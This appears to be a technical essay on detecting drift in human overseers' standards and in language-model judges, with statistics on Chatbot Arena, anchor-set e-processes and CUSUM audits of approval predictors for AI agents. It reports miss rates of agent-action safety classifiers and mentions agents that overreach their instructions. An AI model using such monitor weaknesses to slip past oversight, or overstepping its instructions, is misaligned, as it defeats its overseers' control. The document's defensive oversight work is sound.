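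A fixed model can also behave differently if its operator changes the hidden instructions or the limit on answer length. Only 8 of the 40 models checked had stable answer lengths. Llama-3-70b-instruct's answers grew by about 6% a month although its weights were fixed, so its prompts or settings had probably changed. The rise in rejections was smaller among the length-stable models, but voters also rejected those models less often, 11.9% of the time on average. In proportion to that average, the rise is almost the same as in the full sample, about 10% a month, so the smaller rise doesn't necessarily mean that changes to prompts or settings caused part of the drift.

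### Following the same voter

A site's ratings can fall because its early enthusiasts leave and more critical people replace them. To test for this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. "Both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month when they compared each identifier with itself, and by 2.30 points when they compared the same identifier judging the same pair at least a month apart. The second figure comes from only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68, so it doesn't show that the rise was faster in this group.

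The identifiers come from network addresses, which don't correspond exactly to people. Everyone in an office or student residence may share one address, and one person may vote from home, from work and on a phone. If a critical colleague starts using Arena from the same office, the votes under that office's identifier will become harsher even if nobody's standards have changed. A returning voter with a new address will look like a newcomer. The within-voter results therefore make a changing pool of voters a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out.

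Newcomers were harsher too. People who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair on their first recorded vote. They had probably used other chatbots before coming to the site. Chen and colleagues explain both results with adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge things against all the similar things they have experienced. Voters were no harsher just after seeing a better model, so a single strong answer made little difference.

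The data can't confirm this explanation, because the models' average quality rose almost steadily over time, and anything else that grew steadily would fit as well. The data also can't show whether voters demanded better answers or noticed more flaws in the same answers. In either case, a predictor trained on their earlier votes would become outdated.

### Absolute and relative judgments

Rejecting both answers is an absolute judgment, because the voter compares them with a standard of what is acceptable. Choosing the better answer is a relative judgment. In Chen and colleagues' model, a voter perceives the quality of the two answers as *q*_A and *q*_B and has an acceptance threshold *r*. The voter rejects both when

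max(*q*_A, *q*_B) < *r*

and otherwise prefers the one with the higher *q*. Suppose the answers score 6 and 5. Raising *r* from 5.5 to 6.5 turns a vote for A into a rejection of both, but A is still the better answer.

The votes from 2024 fit this model. Among decisive votes, those that picked a winner, the stronger model won 66.5% of the time, and this rate had a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over those 7.4 months, the 95% interval allows a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction, whereas rejections of both answers became about 14 points more common.

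This change would have affected two simple frozen predictors differently. One always predicts that at least one answer is acceptable, so it is wrong whenever a voter rejects both. Its error rate on the fourteen long-running pairs would have risen from 15.5% to 23.3%. The other always predicts that the voter will prefer the stronger model, and its error rate on decisive votes would have stayed near 33.5% throughout 2024.

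An approval predictor is exposed to this kind of drift because it forecasts an absolute judgment, while a predictor of pairwise preferences may stay accurate for longer. The second point has limits, though. The stronger model's share did fall during 2023, when there were few votes, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below its level in May. Changes in preferences could also cancel out and leave the total steady, for example if voters came to prefer shorter answers from some models and longer ones from others.

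An overseer can't simply replace approvals with comparisons, because the better of two proposed actions may still be unacceptable. The two kinds of question can also produce conflicting answers. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found that people's ethical judgments of the same treatments could reverse depending on, for example, whether they rated the treatments or matched them.

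Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the absolute question but measuring the drift on a fixed reference set. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise across 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction worked because the drift was largely shared by all the models. An overseer could do the equivalent by judging some past cases again.

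### How long a slow rise would go unnoticed

Suppose an overseer becomes stricter at the pace measured on Arena and audits 600 of a frozen approval predictor's decisions a month (20 a day). If the predictor starts with a 10% error rate and each extra rejection becomes an error, the error rate rises by 1.71 percentage points a month, or 0.00285 points with each label. In the first month this adds about five errors to the usual 60, which is less than the ordinary variation of about seven.

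ADWIN's detection delay is proportional to the speed of the rise in the error rate to the power −2/3. After 10,000 labels with a stable error rate, it needed about 960 labels to detect a rise of 10 points per 1,000 labels. The rise here is 3.5 times slower, so the delay should be about 3.5^(2/3) = 2.3 times as long, or 2,200 labels, which is nearly four months. This estimate ignores the effect of a short history, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

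The next table gives delays calculated directly, with errors arriving at exactly their expected rates. The first delay column is for a rise that begins as soon as the predictor goes into use, which is plausible because the rise on Arena had no stable period before it.

| Detector | No quiet labels | 1,000 quiet labels | 10,000 quiet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley, λ = 15 | 1,800 labels (3 months) | 1,400 (2.3 months) | 1,230 (2 months) |
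| DDM | 3,000 (5 months) | 2,150 (3.6 months) | 2,320 (3.9 months) |
| Page-Hinkley, λ = 50 | 3,000 (5 months) | 2,490 (4.2 months) | 2,120 (3.5 months) |
| ADWIN, normal approximation | 3,900 (6.5 months) | 3,060 (5.1 months) | 2,210 (3.7 months) |

DDM is slow because it averages the whole record. If the error rate rises by α with each label, then *m* labels after *n* quiet ones the current rate has risen by α*m*, but the running average has risen by only

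α*m* × ½ × *m*/(*n* + *m*)

The factor of one half accounts for the gradual rise, and the last factor accounts for dilution by old labels, as it does after an abrupt change. When DDM raises the alarm after 1,000 quiet labels, the predictor is wrong on 16.1% of new cases, but its running average error rate is only 12.1%.

Page-Hinkley measures each error against the same kind of average. When it raises an alarm with λ at 50, the error rate is 17.1% and the average has risen to 12.5%, so each new label adds about 0.041 to the score. If the average were fixed at 10%, each label would add 0.066, and the alarm would come after about 2,050 labels instead of 2,490. The CUSUM that an overseer could keep on paper has a fixed baseline and a lower threshold, and I roughly estimate that it would raise an alarm after about 1,000 labels on average, or in under two months. An alarm at that point isn't conclusive,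 because about one in five predictors whose error rate hadn't changed would also set it off within 1,000 labels.

Converting votes to errors this way assumes that every extra rejection adds an error. Some would fall on actions that the predictor already refuses, and would remove an error instead. If one in five extra rejections did this, the error rate would rise only 60% as fast (0.8 − 0.2), and ADWIN's delay after a long history would be about 1.4 times as long. Arena's voters were also members of the public judging chatbot answers, often for fun, and nobody has shown that a person who approves an agent's actions would become stricter at the same pace.

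### Fewer bad cases can make people stricter

In a laboratory experiment closer to approval decisions, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018). At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. That share fell in steps to about 4% for some participants and stayed the same for the others. Those who saw fewer unethical proposals began to reject more of the ambiguous ones, while the others judged them much as before.

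In a simpler version of the task, participants decided whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call some purple dots blue. This happened even when Levari and colleagues warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed.

If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, an agent that learns to propose fewer bad actions could make its overseer stricter about borderline ones. Virtual drift would then cause real drift, and adjusting the error rate for the new mix of actions would not be enough, because the overseer would also judge some actions differently than before.

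The effect can also go the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most research on visual search, people become less likely to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare, and they miss more targets. An overseer who rarely sees a dangerous action might therefore become either stricter or less watchful.

### Telling drift from ordinary inconsistency

People also contradict themselves without any lasting change in their standards. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On repeated cases that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual choice about 10–18% of the time. In the larger of the two experiments, they did so at most 1% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed. These were relative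 judgments, so comparisons can be inconsistent too. Their only advantage on Arena was that the overall preference for the stronger model did not drift.

If people are inconsistent but not changing, a frozen predictor's error rate stays steady as long as the mix of easy and hard cases does, and a detector can treat that rate as normal. To tell inconsistency from a lasting change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each participant's choices in each session. For 55 people, answers to repeated cases were relatively unstable but the fitted models stayed fairly similar, which suggests noise around a steady way of deciding. For 153 others, both were unstable, and models trained on their own choices had an error rate 16 points higher than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. Some of the stable participants gradually relied on fewer features of the patients, perhaps because they had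 worked out what mattered most to them or because they were tired.

Low agreement with one's own earlier labels may also reflect learning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence before and after a long period of annotation. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, and experts reached 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Any change in labelling with practice would lower these figures, so they can't be attributed to carelessness alone.

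The time between two answers to the same case helps to distinguish these possibilities. If a person is merely inconsistent, answers six months apart should differ about as often as answers a day apart, with changes in both directions. If the person's standard has moved, answers further apart should differ more often, and the changes should mostly go one way, as the rejections on Arena did.

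## Language-model judges checked against human labels

Companies often use a language model to grade the output of a chatbot or similar product because people can't read it all. This judge predicts human ratings, much as an approval predictor predicts an overseer's decisions. But the company usually rents the judge from another firm, which can replace it or change its instructions without notice. This is the reverse of the problem on Chatbot Arena, where the models stayed fixed and people's standards changed.

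Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. In all five pairs, the newer model was harsher or more lenient than the older one by more than chance could explain, with differences of up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. So when a product's ratings fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become harsher. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a way to distinguish between these two causes.

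### The anchor set

Before monitoring starts, Li sets aside a fixed group of items that people have already rated, called the anchor set. At regular intervals, a program draws one anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. The set never includes the product's new output, so these scores can shift when the judge changes but not when the product gets worse.

All scores run from 0 to 1. For each re-scored anchor, Li calculates

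gap = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2

which is 0.5 when the two agree and higher when the judge is more generous. The original judge scores the whole anchor set once, and its average gap becomes the baseline. A judge that has always scored 0.10 above people has a baseline of 0.55 and causes no alarm as long as it stays that generous.

### Betting that the judge has changed

Li monitors the gap with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that one can check after every score. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, explain the calculation as a gambling game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets repeatedly that the judge has become more lenient. Each anchor score multiplies the gambler's wealth by

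1 + bet × (gap − baseline)

If the judge hasn't changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, so the multiplier averages 1. No betting strategy then makes money on average, as long as the gambler chooses each bet before seeing the next score. If the judge has become more lenient, good bets make the wealth grow.

Suppose the baseline is 0.55 and the bet is always 1:

| Human score | Judge's new score | Gap | Multiplier | Wealth |
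|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.075 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 1.200 | 1.23 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 1.200 | 1.40 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 1.075 | 1.50 |

The judge scored these six anchors 0.25 above the human labels on average, instead of the usual 0.10. The wealth has grown by half, which is only weak evidence. At this pace, it would reach 100 after about 68 scores.

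Li adjusts the bet as scores arrive. The bet is roughly the average past deviation from the baseline divided by the average squared deviation, so it grows when the deviations are consistently in one direction and stays near zero when they cancel out. A cap keeps the wealth from going negative. With a baseline of 0.55, the cap for this direction is about 1.8. A second gambler bets that the judge has become harsher.

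### Ville's inequality

The alarm threshold comes from a result Jean Ville published in 1939. As stated in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), the result is that if nothing has changed, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. Because the game is fair, the expected wealth at the end is at most 1. If the gambler had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100, the expected wealth would exceed 1, so the chance is at most 1%, however long the game lasts and however often anyone looks at the result.

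Li runs one e-process for each rating criterion in each direction, which makes ten for five criteria. To keep the total false-alarm probability at most 10%, each e-process is allowed a false-alarm probability of 1%, so its threshold is 100.

This guarantee is stricter than one on average run length. The paper's CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, whereas an e-process with a 10% limit on the probability of a false alarm has at least a 90% chance of never raising one.

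The e-process takes longer to detect a change, as the running example shows. Suppose the overseer uses a single e-process on the error stream, with a threshold of 10. The best constant bet for a rise from 10% to 20% doubles the wealth at each wrong prediction and reduces it by a ninth at each right one. These multipliers correspond exactly to the CUSUM's weights, but the CUSUM's score never falls below zero, while the e-process's losses accumulate. After 1,000 labels at the 10% error rate, the wealth is down to about 10⁻¹⁶. Once the error rate rises, the e-process needs about 880 more labels to reach 10, while the CUSUM needs 95 to raise an alarm.

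Li's adjustable bets avoid most of these losses. If errors arrive at exactly their average rates, the delay with these bets is about 245 labels, close to DDM's 239. Chance losses during the quiet period would usually lengthen the delay.

Another solution, from Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo's *E-detectors* (2022), is to start a new gambler at every label and add up the gamblers' wealth. Recent gamblers haven't suffered the old losses, so the total responds quickly to a change. A threshold of 4,800 guarantees an average run length of at least 4,800 labels, the same figure as for the paper CUSUM, but it no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Giving later gamblers smaller stakes, so that the stakes total at most 1, restores that limit, but the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For example, if the gambler who starts at label *t* gets 1/(*t*(*t* +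 1)), the delay is roughly 360 labels when the change comes after 1,000 labels and 470 when it comes after 10,000.

An overseer who can accept a false alarm every eight months is therefore better off with the CUSUM. The stricter guarantee makes more sense when each alarm has serious consequences, such as stopping a product's release.

### Li's comparison of three detectors

Li took 1,498 items from each of two public datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot answers rated on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness. TL;DR contains summaries of online posts rated on four criteria. The original judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

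Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and the judge changed at item 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every five items, which gave 60 anchor scores before the change and 180 after it. Li ran 60 streams for each condition, each with a different random seed and so a different draw of items. The judge changed in one of three ways:

- **A new model.** Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge. On HelpSteer2 it was more lenient on four of the five criteria, by 0.02 to 0.07.
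- **A stricter prompt.** The same model received instructions to penalise every flaw and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Its scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR.
- **An artificial shift.** Li subtracted 0.25 from the scores and added noise.

Three detectors received the same anchor scores: a z-test, Page-Hinkley and the e-process. After every new score, the z-test compared a recent window of gaps with the baseline and raised an alarm if a difference that large had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Li describes this as the usual practice in industry. Page-Hinkley's threshold was set on 60 separate unchanged streams so that it gave false alarms in about 10% of them.

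| Dataset and detector | False alarms on unchanged streams | New model caught | Stricter prompt caught | Artificial shift caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, repeated z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| HelpSteer2, Page-Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% | 100% |
| HelpSteer2, e-process | 3% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| TL;DR, repeated z-test | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| TL;DR, Page-Hinkley | 3% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
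| TL;DR, e-process | 3% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

The z-test's detection rate is the same for every change because it raised an alarm in every stream where the judge changed. On HelpSteer2, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change, and the other 44 counted as detections. Those 44 are weak evidence that the test detects changes, because it also raised an alarm in 45 of 60 unchanged streams. About 29 of the 44 streams would probably have had an alarm after item 300 even without a change.

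Page-Hinkley detected the new judge on HelpSteer2 no more often than it raised false alarms on unchanged streams. One likely reason is that it compared scores with a running average, if Li's version used one. By the end of each stream, three quarters of the anchor scores came from the new judge, so the average would have moved by three quarters of the shift. The e-process used a fixed baseline from the original judge's scores on all 200 anchors. A CUSUM with the same baseline would have been a fairer comparison, but Li didn't test one.

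The e-process had a smaller advantage on TL;DR, where it detected 83% of the switches to the new model and the other method detected 40%. Both methods detected every instance of the larger changes. The e-process was still somewhat faster, with a median delay of 205 items for the stricter prompt, compared with 248 for the other method. The e-process took much longer to detect the new model, about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or 100 to 111 anchor scores.

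With 60 streams per condition, false-alarm rates of 3% and 8% correspond to two and five streams, so that difference could easily be chance, but the difference between 97% and 8% detection is too large to be chance. However, all 60 streams contain the same switch from one model to another, so the 97% doesn't measure how often the method would catch other version changes of similar size.

Li also had each judge score every item only once and reused the stored scores. A live judge often gives slightly different scores to the same item. This variation would add noise to the gaps and make the baseline, which Li treats as exact, an estimate.

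### Too few anchors

Catching the new model required many anchor scores:

| Anchors | Re-scored | Anchor scores after the change | Caught on HelpSteer2 | Caught on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20 items | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | every 8 items | about 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | every 5 items | 180 | 100% | 83% |

The 100% figure appears to include two streams with an alarm before the change, which would explain why the earlier comparison gives 97%. Li varied the size of the anchor set and the re-scoring rate together, so the results don't separate their effects. The re-scoring rate probably mattered more, since the e-process gains evidence only when the judge scores an anchor. A larger set mainly makes the anchors more representative.

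Too few anchor scores can also lead a company to blame the wrong thing. Li's full system includes a second monitor that raises an alarm when the product's ratings fall, and a harsher judge can set it off. The system blames the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows within a set number of items, and otherwise blames the product. With 50 anchors re-scored every 20 items, it blamed the product in 98 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams with the artificial shift. With 200 anchors re-scored every 5 items, it never did. (In half of these streams, the product had also got worse.)

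The stricter prompt was harder to identify as the cause because it lowered scores by less and took longer to show up in the anchors. When the system waited only 50 items for the anchor alarm, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams. Waiting 300 items reduced this to 10 streams but delayed the attribution when the product was the cause.

Sunkavalli needed far fewer anchors, partly because many of the differences between models were large. Re-scoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five differences, and detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. The comparison was also more efficient because it set each essay's new score against its old one, which cancelled out differences between essays. Li's method compares each gap with an average over all anchors, so those differences remain as noise.

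Comparing old and new scores also requires no human labels, but deciding whether the new judge is better or worse than the old one requires them.

### Changes that an average can hide

Li's e-processes detect a change in the average gap, but a judge can change many of its scores while its average moves little. On HelpSteer2, the new model raised the average helpfulness score by only 0.06 but gave a different score to 36% of items.

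Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a more extreme case when they had old and new versions of three models score machine-learning research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each one, but its scores were almost useless for ranking, and 59% of the proposals in the previous version's top 30% fell out of the top 30%. The average score had risen, so a company that looked only at the average might have concluded that the judge was just more lenient and adjusted for it.

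One proposed audit re-scores anchors in about 200 model calls before a new version of the judge goes into use. It checks first for scores bunched on one value, then for changes in the order of the items, and only then for a shift in the average. Recalibration can correct a shift in the average, but a changed order requires scoring the old items again, and if the scores are bunched, the new judge should not be used.

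Gemma 4 graded the anchors 0.30 standard deviations more strictly than Gemma 3 did, but half of the anchors were deliberately clean or flawed examples. On ordinary proposals the difference was 0.11 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. An anchor set for an approval predictor should therefore resemble the agent's usual proposals rather than consist mainly of obvious cases.

### Human labels that never change

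An anchor set with stored human labels can reveal changes in the judge but not in human judgments. If people become stricter and the judge stays the same, the gaps between the judge and the stored labels also stay the same. At the pace measured on Chatbot Arena, the share of answers people reject would rise by about 20 percentage points in a year, and Li's e-process would not detect the change.

If the company updated the judge to match people's new standards, the judge would agree less with the old labels, and the monitor would report the improvement as drift. Li acknowledges that the labels can go stale and recommends renewing them periodically. Detecting a change in people's standards requires having those people judge the stored cases again.

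### Fresh human labels every week

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model judge at Netflix that checks short messages telling viewers why a title might interest them. The system evaluated hundreds of thousands of messages a week and revised or dropped those that failed. Netflix kept collecting new human labels.

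Each week, people rated about 300 of the messages, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three raters assessed each message, and the majority decided the correct label. Kong and colleagues then measured how well the judge and each individual rater matched the majority, for example by the share of bad messages they rejected. The judge passed if

judge's result ≥ raters' average − 2 × raters' standard deviation

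Suppose three raters reject 86%, 90% and 94% of the bad messages. Their average is 90% and their standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge has to reject at least 82%, which is two standard deviations below the average. If the raters reject 75%, 85% and 95%, the limit falls to 65%. Kong and colleagues intended the limit to fall in this way so that a week of difficult messages wouldn't count against the judge, but it also means that careless or inconsistent raters make the test easier to pass. A standard deviation from only three raters is also very uncertain, so the limit could change a lot from week to week by chance.

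During a five-week test with tens of millions of viewers, the judge stayed above the limit on every measure, including for new titles, and no alert triggered retuning. This is reasonable evidence that the judge didn't become much worse at matching the raters in those weeks. Because the labels were new, a large change in the raters' standards could also have shown up as disagreement with the judge, but Li's anchors can't reveal such a change.

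The result doesn't show that the check works, because nobody introduced a known change to test it. The check also treats each week separately, so a judge that got slightly worse every week could stay above the limit for a long time. A CUSUM would add up the small declines. Since the raters saw different messages each week, an alert wouldn't have shown whether the judge or the raters had changed.

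Reading the messages revealed problems that the agreement figures did not show. Some messages compared stand-up specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's writers revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judge follow. A deliberate change of standards therefore reaches both together, so only an unwritten change could create a lasting disagreement between them.

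Five weeks is also too short to learn much about gradual change, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments covered months rather than years. If the raters had become stricter at the pace measured on Arena, they would have rejected about 2 percentage points more messages by the end of the test. With 300 messages a week, chance alone would shift the weekly rejection rate by about that much.

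## Watching a model that predicts an overseer's approvals

An agent that can ask a person for help needs a rule for when to ask. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give one for an idealised learning agent with a human mentor. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about how the world works and another about how the mentor behaves, each with a probability. Before every action it draws one hypothesis from each set at random and calculates *X*, the reward to expect if the mentor took over. It also calculates *Y*, the reward from its own most cautious plan, assuming the worst of its more probable hypotheses about the world. The mentor chooses the action if

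*X* > *Y* + *Z*

where *Z* is a random positive number. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking falls to zero over time, while the agent comes to do at least as well as the mentor.

The proof requires the mentor's true behaviour to be among the hypotheses. These can include a mentor who becomes stricter after a certain date, because a hypothesis may depend on the whole history. But the agent updates its beliefs about the mentor only when it asks, so a change could go unnoticed for longer as questions become rarer. The theorem describes only the long run and does not limit this delay. Random audits avoid the problem by keeping the rate of questions above a fixed minimum.

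### Predicted approvals in use

An approval predictor replaces some of the questions put to an overseer with predicted answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose this for requests to share a user's data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They collected decisions from 205 people and built a model that combines a person's own past answers with those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, or 94.4% when it answered only if confident. Accuracy was 66.9% for people with no history. Its precision was 92.8%. If that figure refers to permissions granted, users would have refused about 7% of them.

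The systems companies have deployed judge actions by written policies and the user's instructions, and don't learn one overseer's standards. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code works in two stages. A quick filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that had gone too far. A slower check of the blocked actions cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The set of overreaching actions had only 52 examples, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

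*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Most actions run inside a restricted environment and need no approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex then found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, and refused 90.3% of synthetic actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

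All these figures come from a single period, so they can't show whether users' standards have changed since. OpenAI also tracks how often users override the reviewer. An override can reveal a wrong refusal, but someone has to audit approvals to find the wrong ones, because an approved action goes ahead without an override.

### Setting the thresholds

Suppose an approval predictor receives 1,000 proposals a day and predicts approval for 800 and refusal for 200. It is wrong on 10% of each group, or 80 predicted approvals and 20 predicted refusals. The overseer has time for 20 audits a day. A random sample of all proposals would contain about 16 predicted approvals and only 4 predicted refusals, so the overseer draws 10 at random from each group and keeps a separate error stream for each.

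Each stream gets the CUSUM that an overseer can keep on paper, with 6 points added for a wrong prediction and 1 subtracted for a right one. The overseer decides to accept one false alarm a year across both streams, and sets the threshold by simulation:

1. Take a stretch of past audits with no apparent change, and build artificial years by drawing whole days from it at random.
2. Run both detectors on these years and count the alarms, all of which are false.
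3. Raise or lower the threshold until the average is one alarm a year.

Simulating a thousand years gives the average to within about 3%. If errors are independent and the error rate is exactly 10%, a Markov chain gives the answer directly, without simulation. A threshold of 48 produces one false alarm per 7,580 labels in each stream, or one every 379 days for the two together.

The simulation is still worth running because real errors cluster and nobody knows the normal error rate exactly. After 50 days each stream has only 500 labels, so its estimated error rate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The overseer can allow for that uncertainty by giving each artificial year a slightly different error rate, which will produce a threshold higher than 48.

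### How splitting lengthens the delay

If the error rate of one stream doubles to 20%, its detector needs about 105 labels to raise an alarm, which takes 10.5 days at 10 labels a day. If both error rates doubled, a single detector on all 20 daily labels would raise an alarm after 5.3 days, and the first of the two separate detectors would do so after about seven days.

Splitting the stream doesn't add false alarms as long as every detector has the same threshold and normal error rate. Each detector raises false alarms in proportion to the number of labels it receives, so the total is still 20 a day. The only drawback of splitting is therefore a longer detection delay. Splitting helps when only one kind of prediction gets worse. The table assumes equal numbers of labels in every stream and an error rate that doubles in only one.

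| Number of streams | Delay with separate detectors | Delay with one detector on all the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 days | 16 days |
| 4 | 21 days | 52 days |
| 8 | 42 days | 124 days |

The overseer can also divide the audits unequally. With 15 audits of predicted approvals and 5 of predicted refusals, the delays would be 7 days for approvals and 21 for refusals. This split makes sense if a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal.

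### Warnings and alarms

| Score in a stream | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 24 | 10 audits a day |
| Reaches 24 (warning) | 50 audits a day in that stream until the score returns to zero |
| Reaches 48 (alarm) | Some decisions return to the overseer, who also checks the cause |

After the error rate doubles, the score reaches 24 in 4.6 days on average. The extra audits then trigger the alarm just over a day later, so the total delay is about 6 days instead of 10.5. If nothing has changed, each stream gives a warning about every six weeks, and the warning lasts under two days. These warnings add about three audits a day on average and raise false alarms to about 1.1 a year.

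The overseer can't take back every decision after an alarm, because 1,000 decisions a day at one minute each would take nearly 17 hours. Suppose 100 of the 800 predicted approvals are for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. After an alarm about approvals, the agent has to wait for the overseer's decision on those 100, while the rest continue as before. After an alarm about refusals, the overseer could decide only the cases where the agent finds no other way forward.

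Anthropic's classifier has a simpler fallback, which returns approval decisions to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. This helps when an agent keeps proposing actions the classifier blocks, but a classifier that has become too permissive would never trigger it.

### A false alarm against a late one

To check an alarm about approvals, the overseer audits 100 fresh predicted approvals and decides 100 past cases again. If this takes two days, the overseer also makes 200 of the returned decisions. A false alarm therefore adds about 400 decisions, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of work.

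A late alarm does harm by letting wrong approvals take effect. Once the error rate doubles, there are 80 more of them every day. The following figures don't account for audits speeding up after a warning.

| Threshold | False alarms a year | Hours spent on them | Delay | Extra wrong approvals before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3.8 | 26 | 7.5 days | 600 |
| 48 | 1.0 | 6 | 10.5 days | 840 |
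| 58 | 0.3 | 2 | 13 days | 1,040 |

Lowering the threshold from 48 to 36 takes about 19 more hours of work a year and prevents about 240 wrong approvals each time the overseer's standards change. That is about five minutes of work for each wrong approval prevented if the standards change once a year, and about ten if they change every two years. The lower threshold is worthwhile for an overseer who usually spends half an hour repairing the damage from a wrong approval, but not for one who can undo most of them with a click.

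### Asking about past cases again

Asking the overseer to judge past cases again helps distinguish changes in the overseer's judgment from changes in the requests, because the requests stay the same. Anchor sets check a language-model judge against stored human labels, whereas this method uses stored answers to check the person.

Suppose the set has 100 cases, and an unchanged overseer would answer 10 of them differently the second time, about five in each direction. If the overseer has become strict enough to refuse another 10, there will be about 15 changes from approval to refusal and 5 the other way. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

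*z* = (*a* − *b*)/sqrt(*a* + *b*)

Here *z* is 10/√20, or 2.2. An unchanged overseer would produce a split at least this skewed towards refusal only about 2% of the time. With 200 cases and the same proportions, *z* would be 3.2.

| New audits | Past cases asked again | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More errors | Answers moved mostly one way | The overseer has changed |
| More errors | Answers much as before | The requests have changed, or the overseer has changed only on matters missing from the set |
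| No more errors | Answers moved mostly one way | The overseer has changed, but the new errors replace old ones |

The way the overseer chooses the cases can create a false result. Suppose an overseer would normally approve 900 of 1,000 cases and refuse 100, but accidentally gives the opposite answer 5% of the time. The record then contains 140 refusals, 45 of them accidental. If the overseer rejudges a set of 50 recorded approvals and 50 recorded refusals, about 17 of the refusals will become approvals, but only about 3 of the approvals will become refusals. The overseer would seem much more lenient although nothing had changed. This can be avoided by drawing the cases without regard to the recorded answer, or by asking the whole set twice at the start and using the second answers as the baseline.

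An overseer who recognises an old case may repeat the earlier answer for consistency, which can hide a real change in their judgment. One of the graders in *Who Validates the Validators?* admitted to repeating answers for this reason. Mixing the old cases unmarked into ordinary audits, changing incidental details such as file names, and leaving long gaps between repeats can help prevent this. With 400 stored cases, the overseer could see a different 100 every three months, so that each case returns only once a year.

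The overseer can also measure the effect of memory by including some old cases that they have not judged again until now. If their answers to these have changed more than their answers to cases of the same age that they have already rejudged, the previously rejudged cases understate the change.

The set also needs new cases as the agent takes on new work, but replacing all of it at once would end the long-term comparison. On Chatbot Arena, people's rejections rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. At that pace, if the set were replaced every three months, the overseer would refuse at most about five more cases in 100 before each replacement, which is hard to tell from ordinary inconsistency. Over a year, the increase would be about 20 in 100. Replacing a quarter of the set each year would preserve most of the comparison. The overseer should keep the original answers for the remaining cases,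 because updating them after each round would restart the comparison.

### Choosing a response

If both checks suggest that the overseer has changed, the predictor needs retraining. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* shows how much responding to drift can matter, beyond detecting it. In its experiments, each response carries a charge: 0.05 units for a label, 0.3 for handing cases to a person, 1.5 for returning to an earlier model and 12 for retraining. The controller hands cases to a person whenever an upper bound on the error rate exceeds 20%. On an artificial image stream that included a gradual change in the correct labels, it had no safety violations and recovered in 58 steps. A system that only raised alarms detected the changes almost as quickly, but had 52 violations and took 185 steps to recover. The controller's charges totalled 21.2 units, compared with 2.6 for the alarm-only system.

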